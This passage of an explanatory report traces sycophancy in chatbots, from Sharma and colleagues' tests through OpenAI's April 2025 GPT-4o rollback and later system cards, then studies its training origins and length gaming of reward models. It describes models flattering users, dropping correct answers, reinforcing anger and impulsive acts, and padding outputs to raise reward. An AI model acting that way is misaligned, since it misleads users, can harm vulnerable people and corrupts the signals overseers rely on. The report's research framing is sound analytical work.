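- *Challenge*: After the assistant answered a question, the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the first.
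- *Answers*: The user suggested an answer but claimed to be unsure. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
- *Mimicry*: The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the human judgments used to train reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Next, they fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

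P(A over B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight in the raters' choices. RLHF uses the same sigmoid to turn reward scores into probabilities, but here the score comes from features a person can read. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

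The features with the largest effects changed the chance that raters preferred a response by about six percentage points. If two responses are otherwise equal, this means a 56% chance instead of 50%, or an α of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although its exact rank depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Raters also favored truthful responses, but they gave flattery some weight it didn't deserve, as they can also do with length.

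It was less clear how much of this preference passed into the finished model. Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and mimicry both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. They also sampled up to 32 responses to each prompt from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, which reduced mimicry and agreement with wrong answers. But sycophancy fell further when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored.

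Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. A reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it, and this one did not.

In another experiment, which used 266 common misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the user's mistake higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response won 45% of the time. Human raters, who were not allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not be enough to fix the problem.

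By the end of October 2023, developers had public tests for sycophancy, evidence about its cause and an inexpensive remedy for at least one form of it. OpenAI's own account of what happened 18 months later shows that little of this had reached its release process.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the last week of April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the events of that week.

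- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to send a new update to users.
- Friday 25 April: The update reaches everyone.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changes the system prompt to limit the damage.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: OpenAI publishes a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).
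- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes the longer account.

Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly because many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The cause was a change in the rewards. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

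An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest response. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs ratings a weight of 0.4, the honest response scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours the flattering one. OpenAI's two posts did not give the actual weights.

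Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone.

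OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and happy users, and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were especially unlikely to catch the sycophancy because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures. An independent check would have had to measure something other than whether people liked the response.

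In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more users test models before release. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

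OpenAI responded quickly once the fault was public, changing the system prompt three days after the rollout began and starting the rollback a day later. But this response is the earliest well-documented stopgap for sycophancy, and its safety lag is 1,186 days from the January 2022 start date or 881 days from the November one. It also reversed only the latest increase in sycophancy. Users went back to an earlier GPT-4o, which a later OpenAI test still found considerably more sycophantic than its successor.

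### Sycophancy results in system cards

OpenAI says it had no sycophancy test for its releases before April 2025. Anthropic staff had published sycophancy scores for Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 in Sharma and colleagues' research paper, but only after the models were in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, reported the company's first sycophancy results since the episode. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. On an offline test designed to resemble real conversations that might provoke sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

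The A/B figures are the more convincing of the two because they come from real conversations rather than a fixed set of prompts, but OpenAI called them preliminary. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score in training, which raises Cotra's difficulty again. If the scorer misses subtle flattery, training can make flattery subtler and still improve the score. An independent test with a different scorer would help rule this out.

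Anthropic also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than its earlier Claude Opus 4.1 in tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool. Two developers have therefore reported large reductions, each using its own test and comparing against its own older model.

OpenAI's later system cards put more emphasis on related harms. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's standard safety tests before release included mental health and emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI reported emotional-reliance scores of 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant, where higher is better. These tests don't measure sycophancy itself, because a model can avoid encouraging emotional dependence and still accept a false claim because the user believes it.

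The chapters on safety, robustness, health and hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) include mental-health and emotional-reliance tests but no sycophancy score to compare with the scores of 0.145 and 0.052 from August 2025. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) likewise covers forbidden content, images and mental health.

August 2025 is therefore the earliest reasonable date for the start of routine testing, about 42 months after the January 2022 start date and 32 months after the November 2022 one. Even this date is generous, because one good table in a system card is only a first step towards routine testing.

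### Why scores differ between tests

In Sharma and colleagues' challenge test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on OpenAI's test. These results can't be compared directly, because the first is a rate of wrongly admitted mistakes and the second is a grade for responses to a different set of conversations. The score for a model that isn't sycophantic can also differ between tests. It is 50% on Perez and colleagues' two-option questions, but zero on a test that counts abandoned correct answers.

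Tests also disagree about what should count as sycophancy. The main ones since 2022 have measured quite different behaviour.

| Test | Situation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues (2022) | A user with a known view asks about a matter of opinion | How often the answer matches the user's view |
| SycEval (2025) | A user challenges an answer to a factual question | Whether the model gives way, and whether this makes its answer right or wrong |
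| ELEPHANT (2025) | A user asks for personal advice | How far the response protects the user's self-image |
| SYCON Bench (2025) | A user keeps disagreeing over five turns | How soon and how often the model changes its position |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared several of these tests on the same openly available models and found that scores on the opinion test rose between the base model and the finished one in all three model families. On ELEPHANT, the tendency to validate the user rose sharply after the base stage, while the tendency to accept the user's framing of a problem was high throughout. Someone who measured only framing would therefore conclude that training had changed little.

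ELEPHANT's results also show why reducing sycophancy on factual questions isn't enough. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that, across 11 models, responses protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human responses did. When researchers presented moral conflicts from both sides, the models told both sides they were right in 48% of cases. A dataset label can't settle who was right in a family argument, so a remedy like Wei and colleagues' is much harder to apply.

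Sycophancy is also hard to measure because agreeing with the user can be correct. A model that gives a wrong answer should change it when the user objects, and a test that doesn't distinguish this from flattery can reward a model for being stubborn. SycEval therefore counts changes towards the correct answer separately from changes away from it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a newer test that labels each of the user's claims by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that the grader can tell fair agreement from flattery.

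Batzner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the model's responses as insincere flattery, which is usually why people call someone a sycophant. One study used crowdworkers, but only to judge overall performance. Researchers can also mistake personalisation for sycophancy when questions begin with a user's biography, since it is sometimes right to adapt an answer to the person asking. Batzner and colleagues recommend a narrower name, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has measured perception.

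This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a measure of how flattering people find a chatbot, but it is much weaker for factual errors. A model that agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446 has failed whether or not the user feels flattered. Perception alone would also be an unreliable test, because successful flattery often goes unnoticed. For example, people who tried the April 2025 update before its release seemed to like it. A good test programme would ask people how they perceive the responses and also check them against the facts.

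### Does a lasting repair exist?

Researchers have continued to find ways to reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested a method that needs neither human ratings nor a list of correct answers. The researchers gave a model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion, and sampled a group of responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many others in the group would give each answer. They rewarded the model both for an accurate prediction and for an answer that was more common than the group had predicted.

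The second part is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. If 60% of the responses are "false" but the group predicted 45% on average, each "false" earns ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29. When everyone expects the group to agree with the user, agreeing earns little, and an honest answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one in a very large group.

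In their main experiment, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method performed about as well as Wei and colleagues' synthetic data from 2023, which needs correct answers but much less computing power. A three-year-old method could still match a new one on factual questions, so a lack of methods doesn't explain why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

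There are better explanations for why sycophancy has lasted. Some remedies reduce a model's general abilities, according to Mytsyk and colleagues' review of earlier work. Users may also dislike the result. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, some complained that the new model was stiff and robotic, according to the data company Surge AI. Warmth and sycophancy aren't the same thing, but a developer that wants to keep its users has a reason to restore some of the agreeableness it removed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that sycophancy often grows in the stage of training that should reduce it, and cites evidence that it can persist in frontier systems.

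The reductions that OpenAI and Anthropic reported are probably real, and GPT-5's figures from live conversations are the best evidence so far of progress in a product. But the published results don't show a lasting fix, which would have to hold through later releases and on a test not used in training. OpenAI used its own sycophancy score to train GPT-5, the main safety chapters of its GPT-5.5 card contain no comparable figure, and Anthropic's figures come from a different test.

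Sycophancy is therefore a censored case, meaning that no lasting repair had been observed by 1 October 2026. On that date, the lag was at least 1,708 days counting from the January 2022 start date, or at least 1,403 days counting from the November 2022 one.

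## Did RLHF cause sycophancy or only amplify it?

The minimum lags of 1,708 and 1,403 days are based on the assumption that RLHF brought sycophancy into products. If base models were already sycophantic, the failure came with the first training shift and the count should start on 11 June 2020. That would add 595 days to the first figure and 900 to the second.

Both sides have good evidence. A mathematical argument shows how RLHF can turn a mild bias among raters into a strong one in the model. But two studies from 2026 tested open models after each stage of training and found that much of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began.

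### How optimising a reward amplifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the older model. If the training does this perfectly, the new model gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(k·r(x, y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the older model, r is the reward and k is 1/β, so a weaker brake means a larger k. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(k·r) and then rescales.

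Let p be the share of the older model's responses that agree with the user, and let the rest correct the mistake. If m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing responses and m₀ the average for corrections, the share of agreeing responses changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The first part can't be negative, so sycophancy rises when m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls when it is smaller.

In an invented example, every agreeing response earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0.5. The table shows the share of agreeing responses after training.

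| Share before training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the last row shows, RLHF only amplifies in the sense that it can't raise the probability of a response the older model would never give. But language models give almost any fluent response some probability. A user who saw a chatbot flatter people 36% of the time would not care that its predecessor did so 1% of the time. For the purpose of dating the failure, a shift that raises its rate from 1% to 36% counts as introducing it into the product.

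A modest bias among raters can produce the gap of 0.5 between the two rewards. Under the formula that ties rewards to human choices, the gap appears when raters choose the agreeing response over the correction 62% of the time, because ln(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5. When this percentage varies between pairs, agreement earns the higher reward on average only if the average of these logarithms is positive, which can fail even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters slightly prefer agreement (55%) in nine pairs out of ten but strongly prefer the correction (95%) in the tenth, the average is about −0.11 and corrections earn more.

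Even then, strong optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose corrections always receive a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses receive 0.5 and the other 10% receive 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing responses then have a lower average reward, 0.75. If they make up 20% of responses before training, k = 0.2 lowers their share to 19%, but k = 2 raises it to 59% because the exponential weights the rare high rewards so heavily. A developer that checked only the average reward would miss this increase.

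To test whether real reward models have such gaps, the researchers took questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each one, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned model it came from.

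These experiments support the mechanism, but because they started with an instruction-tuned model, they can't show how much sycophancy the model had already learned from pretraining or its instruction data. The reward also favoured the correction on most prompts, so RLHF doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy overall.

The same mathematics gives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the increase and leaves the share of agreeing responses at 20%, so a developer that applied it would still ship the sycophancy left by the earlier stages.

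### Testing open models after each stage

A few developers publish copies of their models, called checkpoints, from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) to measure when sycophancy appears.

The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy. For SycEval, they used maths and medical questions and counted only the correct answers that a model abandoned. The other two were the opinion test from Perez and colleagues and ELEPHANT's questions about personal advice. The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. A neutral model scores about 50% on the opinion test.

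| Test and model | After pretraining | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
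| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised tuning (instruction tuning on written examples), every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. The researchers concluded that preference training plays a secondary role and that developers should start addressing sycophancy when they choose data for the earlier stages.

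They also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity during sycophantic and independent answers, and treated the difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. Adding this direction to the activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. Supervised and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all supervised.

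One result from that analysis supports the view that RLHF causes sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones. The preference data did reward sycophancy, as the formal argument requires, but the effect on the finished models was small.

The small effect may not apply to the chatbots of 2022. SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without the separate reward model and PPO stage that OpenAI used. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test (11.7 points) came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage did not reward anyone's approval, and the study does not explain the rise.

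### Two kinds of sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It found that whether RLHF caused sycophancy or only amplified it depends on when the user makes the wrong claim.

In one test, the researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of a multiple-choice question. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one without the claim and how much the claim reduced that lead. They called this reduction the push. The model changes its answer only if the push exceeds the lead. A push of 2 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not of a model with a lead of 5, although the claim has influenced both equally.

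Instruction tuning and preference training make models much more confident in their answers. Together they increased the typical lead of a model's preferred answer by a factor of 2 to 20. A finished model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim influences it just as much.

Every base model tested already gave weight to claims in the prompt, more so when they came from a professor rather than a stranger who is usually wrong, and when the wording was firm rather than hesitant. The researchers checked ten such comparisons in base models and their released descendants across four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect isn't deference, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

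In the other test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning at most 20% at every level of certainty, except among Qwen2.5's less certain answers. Most released models abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and 6% to 52% of their highest-certainty ones.

Most of this change had appeared by the end of supervised tuning, but the effects of later stages differed by developer. Tülu 3 yielded to users most often after supervised tuning, and preference training then made it yield less often. OLMo 2 yielded more often after each stage. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question.

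The researchers concluded that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining, and to give way in conversation during the later stages of training. They think much of the disagreement in earlier work arose because groups had measured different behaviours.

Training after pretraining doesn't explain all sycophancy. On SycEval, which also challenges a model after it has answered, base models had the highest sycophancy scores of any stage in the table above. However, SycEval's rebuttals include invented reasons and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence, while "Are you sure?" contains none. Base models also often wrote malformed answers on SycEval. The measured effect of supervised tuning depends on the checkpoint used for comparison. SmolLM3 scored 65.9% after pretraining, 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training on reasoning text, and 53.4% after supervised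 tuning, so supervised tuning lowered sycophancy compared with the first checkpoint and more than doubled it compared with the second.

### OpenAI's base models

None of these open models was on sale in 2020 or 2022. The start dates for measuring the lag come from OpenAI's products, so tests of OpenAI's own models matter more.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models for sycophancy and published the results in August 2023 as *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Perez and colleagues had found that Anthropic's large base models strongly agreed with users. Nostalgebraist thought this odd because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant the base model is imitating shares the user's views.

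On the questions about language-processing research, GPT-3's largest base model (davinci) agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and a newer base model (davinci-002) 53.5%, both close to neutral. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. A commenter with access to GPT-4's base model reported that it agreed 56.7% of the time.

Ethan Perez, lead author on the Anthropic study, suggested that the two groups had calculated their scores differently. nostalgebraist tried Anthropic's method and got similar results. Another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently, but correcting this moved the two scores only to 56.7% and 52.6%. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models therefore remains unexplained, though different pretraining data is one possible reason.

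An earlier and quicker run by nostalgebraist, on 200 to 400 questions per model, also covered OpenAI's instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 49% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised tuning on written demonstrations | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 60% |
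| text-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model | 93% |

(The text-davinci-002 in this table is the model that Scale called davinci-002. OpenAI later reused the shorter name for a base model.)

The pattern fits the view that human ratings introduced sycophancy into OpenAI's products. The model trained only on written demonstrations was close to neutral, and the two models with the highest scores had learned from raters' judgments. Reinforcement learning was not necessary, since text-davinci-002 reached 95% without it. The gap between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 is hard to explain because OpenAI describes their training in the same way. The two models may have learned from different ratings data or started from different base models.

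### Sycophancy learned from other chatbots

Training data may also explain the difference between OpenAI's models and the open ones. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted a great many chatbot conversations on the web. When a prompt looks like a chat, a base model trained on recent web text may therefore predict the reply that an RLHF-trained chatbot would give. Its sycophancy would then come indirectly from the RLHF applied to another developer's model.

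Supervised tuning has a more direct version of the same problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote much of the supervised data for the models it tested. A model that learns to copy their responses can pick up their raters' tastes without any preference training of its own. In a preliminary check, a set of human preferences collected without such models activated the sycophancy direction less than either the supervised or the preference data did. This hints that the supervised models inherited sycophancy from the commercial ones, but a single dataset isn't enough to establish it.

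The inheritance argument has two weaknesses when applied to pretraining. First, Google's PaLM and the Anthropic models that Perez and colleagues tested predate ChatGPT, yet their larger base versions agreed with users' opinions, so some base models evidently became sycophantic without training on ChatGPT's output. Second, recent base models mostly kept their answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", even when the researchers formatted the prompt as a chat. If these models had learned all of chatbots' habits, they should have changed their answers there too.

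To separate the explanations, a developer could train two base models on the same recent web text, removing chatbot conversations from the text for one of them. The developer would then tune one copy of each base model on responses written by people and another copy on responses written by an RLHF-trained chatbot, and run the same sycophancy tests on all six models.

- If pretraining on human text is the source, both base models will be sycophantic.
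- If base models inherit sycophancy from chatbots, only the one that read chatbot text will be.
- If supervised tuning is itself the source, people's responses will raise sycophancy about as much as the chatbot's.
- If supervised data passes on another model's RLHF, only the chatbot's responses will raise it much.

Giving all six models the same preference training would then show how much RLHF adds. The filter would have to be good, because chatbot text is hard to recognise. It would be easier to run the "Are you sure?" test on open base models released before November 2022, although older models answer fewer questions correctly, so fewer questions would be usable.

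### How far the start date moves

The table shows the lags under each explanation. OpenAI gave only the month for its first instruction-tuned models, so the figures in that row are approximate.

| What brought sycophancy | Start date | Lag to first measurement | Lag to first stopgap | Minimum lag to lasting repair, on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 11 June 2020 | About 30 months | 1,781 days | 2,303 days |
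| Supervised tuning on demonstrations | January 2021 | About 23 months | About 1,560 days | About 2,080 days |
| Training on human ratings, without PPO | 27 January 2022 | About 11 months | 1,186 days | 1,708 days |
| RLHF with a reward model and PPO | 28 November 2022 | At most 33 days | 881 days | 1,403 days |

The earliest date is based on GPT-3, but it is hard to defend for that model because its base version hardly favoured the user's opinion. The date may still be right for deference to factual claims in a prompt. Every recent base model shows this deference, but these studies did not test for it in GPT-3. January 2021 also has little support, because OpenAI's model tuned only on demonstrations was close to neutral. The November date looks too late, because text-davinci-002 was strongly sycophantic before OpenAI released its first PPO-trained model.

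The best single start date is therefore 27 January 2022, so the minimum lag remains 1,708 days. That date may be a few months early, because the jump from 60% to 95% came with text-davinci-002, later in 2022.

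## How did length gaming arise, and was it fixed in the models or only in the scoring?

Length gaming is when a chatbot raises its score by writing longer answers without improving them. It works on reward models and on the human or automatic judges that rank chatbots on public leaderboards. OpenAI described the problem the day it launched ChatGPT, but researchers did not measure how much RLHF depended on length until October 2023. Two major leaderboards introduced corrections for length in 2024. Researchers have also trained less biased reward models, but the published evidence doesn't show a lasting fix in commercial chatbots.

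### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Length gaming starts when raters slightly prefer longer answers. The reward model learns that length predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write longer answers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and so take length as a sign of thoroughness. Sometimes it is, since a full explanation with evidence is often better than a short, vague one. This makes it hard to remove the shortcut without also losing useful detail.

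Suppose a user asks why their bread didn't rise. A good answer explains the likely causes in 100 tokens. A padded answer takes 300 tokens because it repeats the question, lists unlikely causes and ends with a summary. The good answer has a true quality of 1.0 and the padded one 0.8, but the reward model has learned to add 0.002 for every token, so the padded answer scores 1.4 and the good one 1.2.

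Under the pairwise formula for human choices, a difference of 0.2 means raters would choose the padded answer 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. At k = 8, the strongest setting in the earlier sycophancy example, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the padded one 83% of the time.

The obvious correction is to replace the reward r with r − λ × length, where λ is the penalty per token. A third answer, which gives old yeast as the only cause, can show what happens when λ is too large. It has 10 tokens and a quality of 0.4.

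| Answer | Tokens | Quality | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.002 | Score, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 10 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Good | 100 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Padded | 300 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.80 | −1.60 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer wins. The good answer wins when λ exactly cancels the bias, but at λ = 0.01 the curt answer wins, even though it is the worst of the three. Any λ between 0.001 and about 0.0087 would pick the good answer, but a developer can't see the quality column and has to find λ by trial and error. A value that works for the bread question may also be too harsh for a question that needs a long answer.

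### What OpenAI knew by 2022

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models that summarised Reddit posts. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites this work among several studies that had found longer outputs after RLHF. According to the paper, most researchers had dismissed the increase as an artefact of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2020 finding came before OpenAI sold any model trained this way, so it counts as a prediction.

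The first report of length gaming came in the ChatGPT launch post, where OpenAI blamed the model's wordiness on its trainers' preference for longer answers. AIwire (2022) repeated the point on 6 December, less than a week later. The first report came 307 days after the January 2022 start date for RLHF, or two days after the November one.

Ignorance therefore can't explain the delays that followed.

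### How much of RLHF's gain came from length?

Singhal and colleagues published their answer in October 2023, which was 20 to 21 months after the January start date and 10 to 11 months after the November one. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences:

- *WebGPT* contains human judgments of long answers to general questions.
- *Stack* contains technical questions from StackExchange, with users' upvotes in place of direct comparisons.
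- *RLCD* contains conversations for which a language model wrote better and worse responses to order, so its preferences are synthetic.

To measure how much of the increase in reward came from longer outputs, the researchers first grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. Outputs in the same band are similar in length, so length explains almost none of the improvement within a band. These improvements accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The figure for Stack may be higher because its outputs were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to grow.

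They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so a response of 156 tokens earned 1 and a response of 78 tokens earned 0.5. A response could be nonsense and still earn full marks.

Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm to compare the results, with OpenAI models in place of human judges. The win rates below are against the supervised model from which PPO started, so 50% means no improvement. As a further check, they sampled eight responses from that supervised model and kept the longest.

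| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured gain. The simulated judges may also have favored long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledged, but that can't explain all of the gain. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses was longer on average than the output of length-only PPO, yet it had a much lower win rate.

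Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. It kept the usual penalty for departing from the older model, and without that penalty its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler and so leads the model to write more descriptive text. On these tests, a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences did little better than a one-line formula, but this doesn't establish that people want length above all else.

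Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar effect when they trained a model to write summaries. The average output length was 51 with the penalty for departing from the older model and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%.

### Why reward models rely on length

Longer responses had only a modest advantage in the preference data. Always picking the longer response would have matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models relied on length much more heavily. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean a perfect linear increase.

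To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair of responses during training. The reward model never became confident about most pairs. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong. Length is much easier to learn than quality, so a few easy pairs can determine how the reward model scores everything else.

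Balancing the data seems an obvious solution. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, with three different results.

- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The final model wrote shorter responses than before PPO and beat standard PPO 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
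- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62.

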